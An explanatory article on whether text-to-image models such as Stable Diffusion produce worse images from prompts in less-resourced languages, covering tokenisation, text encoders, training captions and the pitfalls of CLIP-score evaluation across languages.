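# Language bias in text-to-image models: do prompts in widely spoken languages yield better images?

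## How a prompt becomes an image, and what quality means

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion brought the technology to the general public in 2022. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, and English captions far outnumber those in any other single language. Prompts in other languages often produce pictures that match the words less closely, which is a form of language bias. The size of the difference depends on the language and the model.

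In *EMoE*, a paper on detecting prompts that a model is likely to handle badly, Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the English prompt "Two teddy bears are sitting together in the grass." and its Finnish translation, "Kaksi nallekarhua istuu yhdessä nurmikolla." A bilingual reader would expect the same picture from both. But none of the Finnish words resembles its English counterpart, so a model trained on few Finnish captions has little information about what they mean.

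### From text to image

Berry and colleagues used a blend of four freely available versions of Stable Diffusion. Like many image generators, Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removing the noise a little at a time.

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units that the rest of the model can process. A common English word such as "bears" is usually one token, while a rarer string such as "nallekarhua" is often split into several. The text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) that steer the image generation. Ideally, two sentences with the same meaning in different languages would get nearly the same vectors, but an encoder trained only on English has not been trained to match them. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder of the original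 CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) tested a version of this model, which picked the right label for a photograph 63% of the time in English and 9% of the time on average in sixteen other languages with plenty of data.

The denoiser then produces the picture. It works on a compressed form of the image, which saves a great deal of computing. At each step it estimates how much of the current state is noise and removes some of it. Berry and colleagues used 25 steps. During each step, layers inside the denoiser compare the half-formed image with the vectors from the text encoder (cross-attention), which guides the picture towards bears, grass and the number two. After the last step, a decoder expands the compressed result into an ordinary image, in this case 512 by 512 pixels.

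The denoiser learns this ability from captioned images. Developers add noise to an image, have the network estimate the noise using the caption's vectors as a guide, and adjust the network to reduce its errors. They repeat this a very large number of times. The network learns how images generally look, from lighting to the texture of fur, and every image contributes to this, whatever the language of its caption. The network also learns to link caption vectors to visual content, but only for words that appear often enough in the captions.

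The captions are rarely ordinary descriptions. The non-profit group LAION built a very large open training set by collecting images from web pages together with their alt text, the short text that a page supplies for people who cannot see the picture (Beaumont, *LAION-5B*, 2022). The research paper of the same name, *LAION-5B* (2022), prints random samples, including "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan" and a shop's title for a spiral notebook. The set holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs. About 2.3 billion have English text, and 2.2 billion are spread over more than a hundred other languages. The rest, often just names, could belong to any language. *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports a download of about 5.1 million Finnish pairs. If that was the whole Finnish share, LAION-5B has some 450 English captions for every Finnish one.

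A person who types Finnish into a commercial service may never encounter the problem directly, because existing systems for multilingual image generation typically translate the prompt into English first, according to *NeoBabel* (2025). Many people run open models without this step, so the model on its own is still worth testing. *SoS* (2026), a study of seven models in 13 languages, notes that most text-to-image models do not advertise multilingual support.

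### Alignment and visual appeal

A "better" image may match its prompt more closely or be more pleasant to look at. *WeGenBench* (2026) defines the first quality, text-image alignment, as the degree to which the image "faithfully reflects" the text. The second, visual appeal, is how attractive the image looks, regardless of the prompt. For the teddy-bear prompt, a beautiful picture of two live bears in a meadow gets an essential point wrong, while a clumsy drawing of two teddy bears on a lawn is well aligned but unattractive.

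Recent evaluation work separates an image's visual quality from its alignment with the prompt. Human raters for *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) judged the two as separate tasks. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) also uses different prompts for each. It tests alignment with prompts full of checkable conditions and visual quality with looser ones, on the ground that too many conditions can interfere with judging how an image looks. Among automatic measures, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) classifies those that ignore the prompt separately, as "image-only" metrics.

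The choice of measure can reverse the result of a comparison between languages. Berry and colleagues translated 10,000 English prompts into Finnish and rated the images from both sets with two automatic scores. Aesthetic Score, which estimates visual appeal from the image alone on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged slightly higher for the Finnish prompts (5.917) than for the English ones (5.738). Image Reward, which predicts human preference based on both the image and the prompt, averaged lower for Finnish (−2.143) than for English (0.270).

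The denoiser can produce a clean, well-lit image even from an unfamiliar prompt because it has no step for flagging the prompt and stopping. It removes noise until the last step whatever vectors it receives, using what it learned in training about how pictures generally look. When the vectors carry little usable information, the content drifts towards whatever was frequent in the training images.

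Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this behaviour in Midjourney. They use the term "default images" for pictures that closely resemble each other although their prompts have nothing in common. They wrote 130 short prompts that were likely to be unfamiliar to the model: made-up names, misspellings, web addresses, and ordinary words from Finnish and from Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. For the two languages, they chose words with no relatives in better-known languages, such as "hevonen", the Finnish word for horse. Unrelated prompts repeatedly produced the same few pictures. One motif, a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, appeared so often that it was labelled "Lady-Birdhead". The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping groups of default images.

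These were mostly single words or short phrases, and the researchers kept the random starting noise fixed, which makes repeats easier to spot. When longer prompts also contained familiar words, the model built its picture from those words instead of producing a default image. A full Finnish sentence therefore won't necessarily produce a Lady-Birdhead. But the teddy-bear sentence shares no words with English, so it contains little that the model can use in this way.

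People notice default images, but not reliably. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 participants four images with their prompts and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. An image that matched its prompt averaged 4.6, and a default image averaged 2.4. A third image was shown with a prompt for a woman with a black raven on top of her head, but the researchers had generated it with a nonsense word in place of "raven". It averaged 4.9. The image looked almost as if a raven could be there, which was enough for most participants. With only one image per condition, the difference between 4.9 and 4.6 isn't meaningful, but people can evidently be satisfied with an appealing image even when it leaves out a word from the prompt. Alignment is therefore the most important sense of quality when comparing prompt languages.

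### Speakers and data

A language is widely spoken if it has many speakers, and well-resourced if much text and many captioned images are available for training a model. A language can have either property without the other, but Spanish, French and Russian have both, so the two are easy to confuse.

Javanese is widely spoken but not well-resourced. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, give it 68 million speakers and report negligible content on the platforms that supply training text for language models. They contrast it with Icelandic, which has 350,000 speakers and a substantial presence online. Icelandic is rich for its size more than in absolute terms, though, and where captioned images are concerned Norwegian makes a clearer example of a well-resourced language with few speakers. It has roughly five million of them and, in the statistics that Beaumont gives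 for LAION-5B, 49 million image-text pairs. That puts it among the eleven most frequent languages after English. Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, is not on the list. (Software assigned the language labels, and it makes mistakes on short captions, so the counts are approximate.)

It is harder to say how common cases like Javanese are. Khanna and Li place about 2,000 languages, 27% of the world's total, in a class they call "Invisible Giants". These have a strong base of speakers but hardly any presence online. However, the dividing line is the median language, and only a few hundred languages have a million speakers or more, so most of the class must have far fewer speakers than Javanese.

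A language can have little data even if it has many speakers. In Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes two ways this happens. The language may have little digitised material, as with Swahili, or it may have the material but lack the means to do computational work with it. Koyejo, like Khanna and Li, is talking about text for language models. Image generators also need pictures captioned in the language, so a language with a fair amount of online text may still have too few captioned pictures.

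### Two kinds of bias

Language bias can mean that an image generator works worse for some users. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez (2022) made an early test of this in *Text to Image Generation*. They had five plain English prompts, such as "a small kitchen with a low ceiling", translated into Spanish, Basque and Latin, and tried all four versions on DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Craiyon, a small open-source generator. Spanish prompts did about as well as English ones on DALL-E 2 and Craiyon, but Midjourney left out part of their content. With Basque and Latin, Midjourney's pictures had no relation to the prompts, and the other two generators also did much worse than in English. The test used only five prompts and compared the images by eye, without scores, so it cannot establish how large the loss was, and all three tools have since changed. *PaMuk-Bench* (November 2026) measures the gap between English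 and six other languages on four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Bias can also lie in how the images depict people, even when a model follows the prompt perfectly. Suppose that users ask in English, Hindi and Japanese for a family at breakfast, and each gets a convincing image of one. Alignment is equally good in all three cases, but the faces, the food and the kitchen may change with the language of the prompt, or they may look American every time. *SoS* deals with the changes between languages. Native speakers translated prompts of one fixed pattern into the 13 languages, and the seven models generated an image for each prompt from the same random seed, so that little except the language varied.

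In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report that prompts in various languages often produced culturally neutral images or ones with an English slant. They count this as a failure because they think a language carries cultural connotations that the image should preserve. Someone who worries about stereotypes could reasonably prefer a model that draws no conclusions about people from the language of the request. Both would count it as a failure if the image left out objects the prompt asked for, such as the teddy bears.

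Reducing one of the two biases can also worsen the other. *CTA-Flux* (2025), a paper on Chinese prompts, distinguishes a gap in language handling from a gap in visual and cultural content, and warns that translating a prompt into English loses culture-specific meanings. Translation may therefore help the model follow the prompt but make the images more uniform.

Reviriego and Merino-Gómez found that the match between images and prompts worsened most in languages that are "not widely used", and Berry and colleagues found that, across 25 languages, those with more native speakers generally did better. Spanish can't show whether the number of speakers or the supply of captioned pictures matters more, because it has many of both. Comparing languages such as Javanese, which has more speakers, and Norwegian, which has more captioned pictures, can separate the two. Javanese prompts should produce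 better-matched images if the number of speakers matters more, and Norwegian prompts should if the supply of captioned pictures does.

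## Where a prompt loses its meaning: training data, tokens and the text encoder

The supply of captioned training pictures limits what a model can understand. The tokeniser and the text encoder then lose more of the prompt's meaning, and they lose much more in some languages than in others.

### Captions in the training data

English captions make up about 40% of the LAION-5B collection. *LAION-5B* reports that Russian, the next most common language, accounts for 10.6% of the multilingual part. That is about 240 million image-text pairs, a tenth of the English total. French, German, Spanish and Chinese each make up between 6% and 8% of the multilingual part.

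Stable Diffusion, the best-known generator built on LAION-5B, was not trained on most of those captions. Its developers used the English subset and two smaller selections of high-resolution and attractive images. A language can therefore have tens of millions of captioned pictures in LAION-5B but contribute very few to the model's training.

LAION's filtering may have hurt some languages more than others. LAION used CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded the pairs that matched poorly, about 90% of 50 billion. English pairs needed a similarity of at least 0.28. For other languages, LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. The filter probably discarded many good captions in languages that this version had not learned well. LAION's earlier set of 400 million pairs was even more skewed toward English. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*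 (2022) reports that about 95% of it was in English and less than 0.1% in Arabic or Hindi.

Outsiders know less about the data behind other models. OpenAI released CLIP but not the 400 million pairs it learned from, and public information about recent generators mostly covers the text encoder and the intended languages. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a model built for Chinese and English from the start. *MuLan* (Xing, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) names two more generators with extensive Chinese training data, Hunyuan-DiT and Kolors. It also lists two sets of high-quality training images, with 4 and 15 million pairs, that both have captions in a single language. Developers rarely target Finnish or Hindi, and *SoS* lists no support for either in any of its seven models.

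### Splitting the prompt into tokens

A tokeniser reflects the text used to build it. CLIP's uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats. In English text, "t" and "h" merge early, "th" and "e" soon after, and eventually most common words become single tokens. CLIP's vocabulary is limited to 49,408 entries. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (Habibi, Firdaus and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 of them contain Thai letters and none contain Burmese, Khmer or Lao letters.

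The teddy-bear prompt shows how differently three languages start out. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, the Finnish "ä" takes two, and every character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. (The counts leave out spaces and treat Hindi vowel signs as separate characters.)

| Language | Prompt | Words | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Two teddy bears are sitting together in the grass. | 9 | 42 | 42 |
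| Finnish | Kaksi nallekarhua istuu yhdessä nurmikolla. | 5 | 39 | 40 |
| Hindi | घास पर दो टेडी बियर एक साथ बैठे हैं। | 9 | 28 | 84 |

The English bytes merge into roughly ten tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The Finnish prompt has fewer words, but they are rare in English text, so they mostly stay split into several tokens. For Hindi, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) found in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* that the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs about one token per character. At that rate, the Hindi prompt would take nearly thirty tokens. Over 2,009 translated sentences, Hindi took 4.43 times as many tokens as English with Qwen2.5's tokeniser, but only 1.57 times as many with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The excess therefore comes mostly from the tokeniser's vocabulary rather than from Hindi itself.

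A language can be widely spoken and still be poorly tokenised. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) identifies Hindi, Bangla and Urdu as examples. One explanation it offers is that many people write online in English to reach a wider audience, even when English is their second or third language.

Splitting a word into bytes makes it harder to learn but preserves its spelling. The tokeniser of T5, a Google language model that several image generators use as a text encoder, can't split words into bytes, so it replaces characters outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" token. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, tested Flan-T5, a later version with the same vocabulary, on 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. In 42% of the languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, more than a tenth of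 the characters became unknown. A Japanese prompt about a bear and another about a train can therefore reach the encoder as nearly the same string of unknown tokens, and no later stage can recover the difference.

T5 handles some languages well partly by chance. Flan-T5 needed 1.50 times as many tokens for Romanian as for English, but 2.23 times as many for Spanish, a far bigger language online. T5's developers included German, French and Romanian when they built the vocabulary because they wanted to test translation from English into those languages.

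A poor tokeniser need not prevent a model from learning a language if it preserves the letters. Habibi and colleagues compared two small CLIP-style models of the same design, both using CLIP's English-centred tokeniser. The model trained on English captions ranked the correct Thai caption in its top ten for 1.1% of the test images. The other, which was also trained on Southeast Asian data and to imitate a larger multilingual model, did so for 35.4%. With enough examples, a model can evidently learn Thai from fragments.

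### Length limits and romanisation

Fragments cause a second problem because encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. CLIP's limit is 77, including the markers for the start and end of the text. Habibi and colleagues ran 1,000 English captions and their machine translations through its tokeniser:

| Language | Average tokens per caption | Captions over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8 | 0.0% |
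| Javanese | 22.3 | 0.1% |
| Indonesian | 24.1 | 0.2% |
| Thai | 50.9 | 5.7% |
| Vietnamese | 66.3 | 22.6% |
| Burmese | 132.1 | 94.8% |

Generators usually cut the excess from the end of the prompt. Burmese and Hindi put the verb last, so this removes the action before the rest of the sentence. Newer encoders accept longer prompts. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building image generators, sets the limit at 256 tokens for most encoders. FLUX.1, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, accepts 512 through its T5 encoder, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). Short prompts in Finnish or Javanese fit even within CLIP's 77 tokens, so length explains little of what goes wrong with them.

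Users of other scripts can also write their prompts in Latin letters (romanisation), as many Hindi speakers already do when they type on a phone. Arimbur and colleagues found that romanised Hindi took 0.43 times as many tokens as Devanagari with Qwen2.5's tokeniser, but 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's. Romanisation therefore saves tokens only where the tokeniser handles the original script badly.

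Romanisation can also make English loanwords recognisable to the encoder. In the Hindi prompt above, "टेडी बियर" is "teddy bear" in Devanagari spelling. Someone typing in Latin letters would probably write "ghaas par do teddy bear ek saath baithe hain", which gives an English-trained encoder the two most important words. Software that converts letter by letter may instead produce something like "tedi biyar", which helps the encoder less. The words "ghaas" (grass) and "baithe" (sitting) remain unfamiliar either way. *PaMuk-Bench* used automatic romanisation for its Arabic and Hindi prompts on two generators with T5 encoders, and these two languages still scored lowest on both.

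### What the text encoder has to achieve

In the notation of Xing and colleagues, if x₁ and x₂ are the same prompt in two languages and L is the encoder, then L(x₁) and L(x₂) should be nearly equal. The denoiser would then receive almost the same vectors for the Finnish "nallekarhua" as for "teddy bears", and it would not matter that it had never been trained on a Finnish caption.

Xing and colleagues describe two ways of training an encoder to do this. The first uses captioned images. CLIP's training moves each caption's vector towards the vector of its picture and away from those of other pictures. If photographs of bears have captions in Finnish and English, the captions in both languages end up near the photographs and therefore near each other. The second method uses translated sentences instead of images. It trains a new encoder to give a Finnish sentence the same vector that an existing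 encoder gives its English translation, by minimising the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖L_new(x_fi) − L_old(x_en)‖².

CLIP's original training data gave it little chance to learn such matches. In Geigle and colleagues' photograph-labelling test, its accuracy was 63% in English and 0.6% in Arabic. A model of the same type, trained on all of LAION-5B with a multilingual language model as its text encoder, reached 62% in English and 25% in Arabic. The method therefore works across languages, though a wide gap remains.

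T5 learned from text alone, which turned out to be an advantage in English because a model learns more grammar from text than from captions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's generator Imagen, reports that human raters judging text-image alignment preferred images made with a large T5 encoder over those made with CLIP in all eleven categories of prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine the two encoders. According to *oboro* (2025), CLIP supplies what to draw and T5 supplies how the parts relate to each other. In the tests of *Follow the Flow* (2025), CLIP concentrated most of a prompt's meaning in one summarising token, while T5 spread it over many. The combination adds little for a Hindi prompt, since both encoders learned mainly from English.

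Multilingual language models such as Qwen and Google's Gemma are a third option. They learn by predicting the next token in large amounts of text, much of it not English, and some newer generators use them in place of CLIP and T5. For example, Sana uses Gemma as its encoder, and Kolors uses the Chinese model ChatGLM. *Seedream 2.0* explains that neither CLIP nor T5 handles Chinese well, whereas such language models often do.

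### Why a multilingual encoder may not be enough

Developers can't simply plug Qwen into a finished generator, because the denoiser has learned to work with one particular encoder's vectors, and another encoder arranges its vectors differently. The vectors may also differ in length. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LDGen*, had to convert Qwen's vectors of 3,584 numbers to T5's length of 4,096. They found that the two sets of vectors differ so much that training directly on Qwen's can become unstable. *Seedream 2.0* reports the same difficulty.

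Training the denoiser with the multilingual encoder from the start avoids the mismatch, but if the captions are all in English, the denoiser learns to interpret only the encoder's vectors for English text. A language model has to represent which language it is processing in order to predict the next word. Its vector for a Finnish sentence may therefore lie some way from the vector for the English translation, in a region that the denoiser never encountered in training. This would help to explain why Scale-RAE, a generator with Qwen as its encoder, scored less than half as high with Arabic and Hindi prompts as with English ones in *PaMuk-Bench*. Similarly, Kandinsky 2.1 has an encoder that builds on XLM-R, a language model for about a hundred languages, yet *SoS* lists Kandinsky 2.1 as supporting only Russian and English.

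Some evidence suggests that a multilingual encoder can also help on its own. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, a Google paper, compared generators that differed only in their text encoder, all trained on the set of captions that was about 95% English. The generator with T5 understood prompts in five European languages but seemed to ignore those in Greek, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The one with ByT5, a multilingual relative of T5 that processes text byte by byte, understood other languages better, though these results were preliminary. In English, raters judged that the T5 version's images matched the prompt better on 60% of prompts. This may be because ByT5 had learned from about 70 times less English text, or because the researchers had not tuned the settings for it.

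The two findings are compatible if what matters is how closely an encoder's vectors for translations of the same text agree, rather than how many languages it has learned. Xing and colleagues relied on this agreement when they chose an encoder already aligned through multilingual captions and trained a small connecting network on English captions alone. They reported nearly equal scores across languages.

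### How the denoiser fills the gap

In cross-attention, the denoiser computes a query vector q for each region of the half-formed image. For each token i it computes a key vector kᵢ, which it compares with the query, and a value vector vᵢ, which holds the content to pass on. The region receives a weighted mixture of the values, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, with the weights

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

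where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights always add up to 1, however badly the keys fit the query.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, for "bears", "grass" and "two", and a bear is taking shape in one region. If the comparison (the term in brackets) gives 4, 0 and 0, "bears" gets 96% of the weight and the others 2% each. For a poorly encoded prompt, the comparison might give 0.2, 0.1 and 0, making the weights 37%, 33% and 30%. Every other region would receive much the same blend, so the blend would contain almost no information about where the bears end and the grass begins.

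Newer generators such as FLUX.1 put the text and image vectors into one sequence and apply the same formula to all of it (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *X2I*), so a region can also draw on the rest of the image. If the prompt's vectors match nothing, most of the weight can go to the image vectors.

The denoiser can cope with such input because it has practised without any prompt. Developers usually delete the caption from a share of the training examples, 10% in the case of Xing and colleagues. They do this to make a technique called guidance possible. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

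estimate = without + g × (with − without),

where g is a number greater than 1. For a well-encoded prompt, the difference points towards teddy bears. For a poorly encoded one, it points wherever the fragments happen to lead. If many unfamiliar prompts produce similar vectors, guidance pushes all of them towards the same content.

This could explain default images, such as the overlapping groups that Simonen and colleagues got from unrelated Tagalog words, but that remains a conjecture because Midjourney has not published how its model works. It is easier to explain why such pictures look attractive, at least for Stable Diffusion. That model was trained partly on images selected by an automatic rating of their looks, so its output tends to look good even without useful directions.

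### Shared words and a shared alphabet

Some prompts in other languages succeed because parts of them resemble English. A Finnish prompt that includes "pizza" contains one word that an English-trained encoder was trained on, and a French prompt may contain several, such as "animal" or "table". Xing and colleagues observe that generators with CLIP encoders work to some extent in Romance languages such as French but perform much worse in East Asian ones. Foreign captions that slip into supposedly English training data probably help too, and they are most likely to be in languages that the sorting software can mistake for English.

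Geigle and colleagues' results for the original CLIP fit this pattern. The model chose the right label 10.7% of the time in Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch, and 7.3% in Azerbaijani, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters. In Arabic, which has many times more speakers than either, it was right only 0.6% of the time. The label lists differ in length between languages, which affects the difficulty, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

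Latin script does not guarantee that a text encoder will interpret a prompt correctly. Habibi and colleagues tested MobileCLIP2, a compact CLIP-style model, on captions in three Southeast Asian languages. The model ranked the right caption in its top ten for 71.2% of images in Indonesian, 11.9% in Vietnamese and 3.6% in Thai. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, but with so many accents that about half of its tokens in CLIP's tokeniser are fragments of characters. Arimbur and colleagues found that Mizo, a language of north-east India written in plain Latin script, needed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English with every tokeniser they tried. Some words are also spelled like unrelated English ones. "Barn" means child in Swedish and "home" means mould in Finnish, so an English-trained encoder may steer the picture towards the English meaning.

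Script can therefore distort a comparison between languages with many speakers and languages with much training data. If Norwegian prompts did better than Hindi ones, the alphabet might be part of the reason. Javanese is usually written in Latin letters today, so comparing it with Norwegian is fairer, although Norwegian still has the advantage of being related to English and having many similar words, such as "hus" (house) and "katt" (cat).

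## Scoring images with CLIP across languages

Comparing prompts in two languages, such as Norwegian and Javanese, takes thousands of images, and having people rate that many is slow and expensive. Most researchers therefore estimate text-image alignment with the CLIP score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *CLIPScore* to judge software-written captions for photographs, and they could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Researchers who study image generators use the same calculation to judge how well an image matches its prompt.

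### How CLIP learns to match images and texts

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each produces a single vector. In ViT-B/32, the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and condenses them into 512 numbers. The text encoder condenses the caption's tokens into another 512. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

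cos(c, v) = c·v / (‖c‖ ‖v‖),

measures how similar they are. It is 1 if the caption vector c and the image vector v point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The training data came from about 500,000 search queries, including common words, two-word phrases and names, with up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. During training, the encoders process a batch of N pairs at a time, and the software computes the cosine sᵢⱼ of every image i with every caption j. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, write the quantity that the training minimises as

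L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ)) + log(e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼᵢ/τ))].

The left-hand fraction is the weight of an image's own caption divided by the total weight of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the same ratio for a caption's own image among all the images. As the correct pairs' cosines rise above the rest, both fractions approach 1 and L approaches 0. The temperature τ controls how large the difference in cosine must be. At τ = 0.01, for example, a caption whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the other's weight.

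A correct pair therefore needs a higher cosine than the mismatched pairs it is compared with, but not a cosine near 1. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that matching pairs have higher cosines than the others, but that these cosines are still far from 1. Image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate narrow cones. This separation exists even before training, when the encoders have random weights, and ordinary CLIP training doesn't remove it.

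### The score and its baseline

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values generally lay between 0 and about 0.4. They multiplied by 2.5 to stretch this range to roughly 0 to 1:

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The maximum turns any negative value into 0. In theory the score can reach 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out, but real pairs come nowhere near that. Other researchers, including the team behind *PaMuk-Bench*, use a factor of 100:

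CLIP score = 100 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

Suppose the English caption has a cosine similarity of 0.314 with the image from the English teddy-bear prompt and 0.164 with the image from the Finnish prompt.

| Prompt | Cosine | Angle | 2.5 × max(cos, 0) | 100 × max(cos, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.314 | 71.7° | 0.785 | 31.4 |
| Finnish | 0.164 | 80.6° | 0.410 | 16.4 |
| Language gap | 0.150 | 8.9° | 0.375 | 15.0 |

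These cosines are realistic. Berry and colleagues reported average scores of 31.39 for English prompts and 16.41 for Finnish ones, apparently after multiplying the cosines by 100.

On either scale, the Finnish image gets 52% of the English score, but this does not mean it is half as well aligned, because unrelated images and texts do not score 0. The two cones lie at a fairly steady angle to each other, so even a random pair usually has a positive cosine. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) reports an average of 0.178 for 22,200 deliberately mismatched pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.044. All of those images and texts dealt with safety on construction sites, so pairs on unrelated subjects would probably score lower.

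Other data suggest a much lower baseline. In *PaMuk-Bench*, one generator's images from Arabic prompts have the lowest average score, 4.91 on the 100 scale, or a cosine of about 0.05. Those images are very unlikely to match their captions worse than random images would, so the baseline for that set is probably near 0.05 or below.

The interpretation depends heavily on the baseline b, the score of unrelated pairs. Alignment in Finnish is (0.164 − b) / (0.314 − b) of that in English, or 43% for b = 0.05, 30% for b = 0.10 and 9% for b = 0.15. A researcher can find b by scoring each image against captions that belong to other images. Without b, a percentage loss in CLIP score has no clear meaning, although the order of the languages is still informative.

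The baseline is also one reason not to compare scores from different versions of CLIP. Versions differ in architecture and training data, so their typical cosines for good and bad matches differ too. Gomes and colleagues tested 19 public versions, with training sets from 400 million to 5 billion pairs. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, *PaMuk-Bench* used the larger ViT-L/14, and *SoS* used a still larger version trained on LAION's data. *SoS* repeated its analysis with a different model and found smaller values but the same pattern across languages and generators. A score of 19.4 for Danish in *PaMuk-Bench* therefore doesn't show that its generator handled Danish better than Berry and colleagues' model handled Finnish. Such comparisons are sound within one study that uses one version and one set of captions.

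### The choice of reference caption

With an image from a Finnish prompt, a researcher has to decide which text to score it against: the Finnish prompt itself or its English original. Let I_en and I_fi be the images from the two prompts, t_en and t_fi the two texts, and s(I, t) the CLIP score of an image with a text. With the English caption as the reference, the language gap is

s(I_en, t_en) − s(I_fi, t_en).

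Only the image differs between the two terms, so the gap measures what the generator lost when it received Finnish instead of English. With the translated prompt as the reference, the gap becomes

s(I_en, t_en) − s(I_fi, t_fi) = [s(I_en, t_en) − s(I_fi, t_en)] + [s(I_fi, t_en) − s(I_fi, t_fi)].

The left-hand bracket is again the generator's loss. The right-hand bracket is the change in a single image's score when its caption switches from English to Finnish, which does not measure the generator's performance. If a generator handled Finnish perfectly, its image might still score 31 against the English caption and 12 against the Finnish one, because CLIP learned little Finnish. The researcher would then record a 19-point gap even though the generator performs equally well in both languages.

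A search test in *PaMuk-Bench* shows how much the scorer can contribute to differences between languages. CLIP ranked real photographs by their similarity to each caption in a set covering seven languages. No generator was involved, so any difference between languages comes from CLIP and the translations. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each caption: 1 if the first correct photograph is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.

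| Language of the caption | Original CLIP | CLIP with a multilingual text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.471 | 0.552 |
| Italian | 0.106 | 0.457 |
| Danish | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| Romanian | 0.044 | 0.409 |
| French | 0.162 | 0.400 |
| Arabic | 0.004 | 0.342 |
| Hindi | 0.001 | 0.307 |

With the original CLIP, a Hindi caption was practically useless for finding its photograph. A CLIP score against a Hindi prompt would be just as uninformative about a generated image, however good the image was. The multilingual encoder (XLM-R) helps a great deal, but Hindi and Arabic still trail English by a wide margin. It is therefore still hard, though less so, to tell whether a low score in these languages reflects a poor image or the scorer's weakness in the language.

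Berry and colleagues and the *PaMuk-Bench* team both scored images against the English original. That is the better choice for measuring a generator's language gap, but it assumes that the translation and the original mean the same, and sometimes they can't. English "doctor" leaves the person's sex open, while Arabic, Hindi, Romanian and French often force the translator to choose. If a Romanian prompt specifies a woman and the image shows a man, scoring against the English caption misses the error. CLIP may also associate an English word with the pictures that usually appear with it on English-language websites. An Indian breakfast might then score lower for "breakfast" than a plate of pancakes, even though it is a good response to the Hindi prompt.

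Many real prompts have no English original, so a researcher must either score them with a multilingual CLIP or translate them into English for an English-only one. Gomes and colleagues compared these options on captions that native speakers had written in five languages. The task was to tell which pairs of photographs a caption described. In the harder version of the test, the multilingual model was right 87.0% of the time in Turkish, against 79.1% for translation. Translation did better in Tamil (85.3% against 74.7%) and Swahili (70.1% against 65.3%). The results are less certain because CLIP works on single images and the captions described two at once, but they suggest that translating into English is safer for languages in which a multilingual CLIP has had little training data.

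Images can also be scored without using any text. *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined and corrected CoCo-CroLa, a benchmark that has generators draw 193 everyday concepts, such as a rock or a table, from prompts in English and seven other languages. For each concept, it uses only CLIP's image encoder to compare nine images per language with nine from the English prompt, then averages the 81 cosine similarities. A generator scores well if, say, its Japanese prompts produce much the same pictures as its English ones. CLIP's knowledge of Japanese no longer matters, but the method treats the English pictures as correct and can miss differences between things that look alike. For the concept "bike", one generator drew bicycles from the English prompt and motorcycles from the Japanese one, which hardly affected the score.

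### Translation errors in the prompts

The generator drew motorcycles because CoCo-CroLa's Japanese word for "bike" was a mistranslation. With the right word, it drew bicycles. CoCo-CroLa combined several commercial translation systems with a multilingual dictionary network so that languages could be added without hiring speakers of each. Saxon and colleagues had three of the lists checked by proficient speakers, who marked 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese as possible errors.

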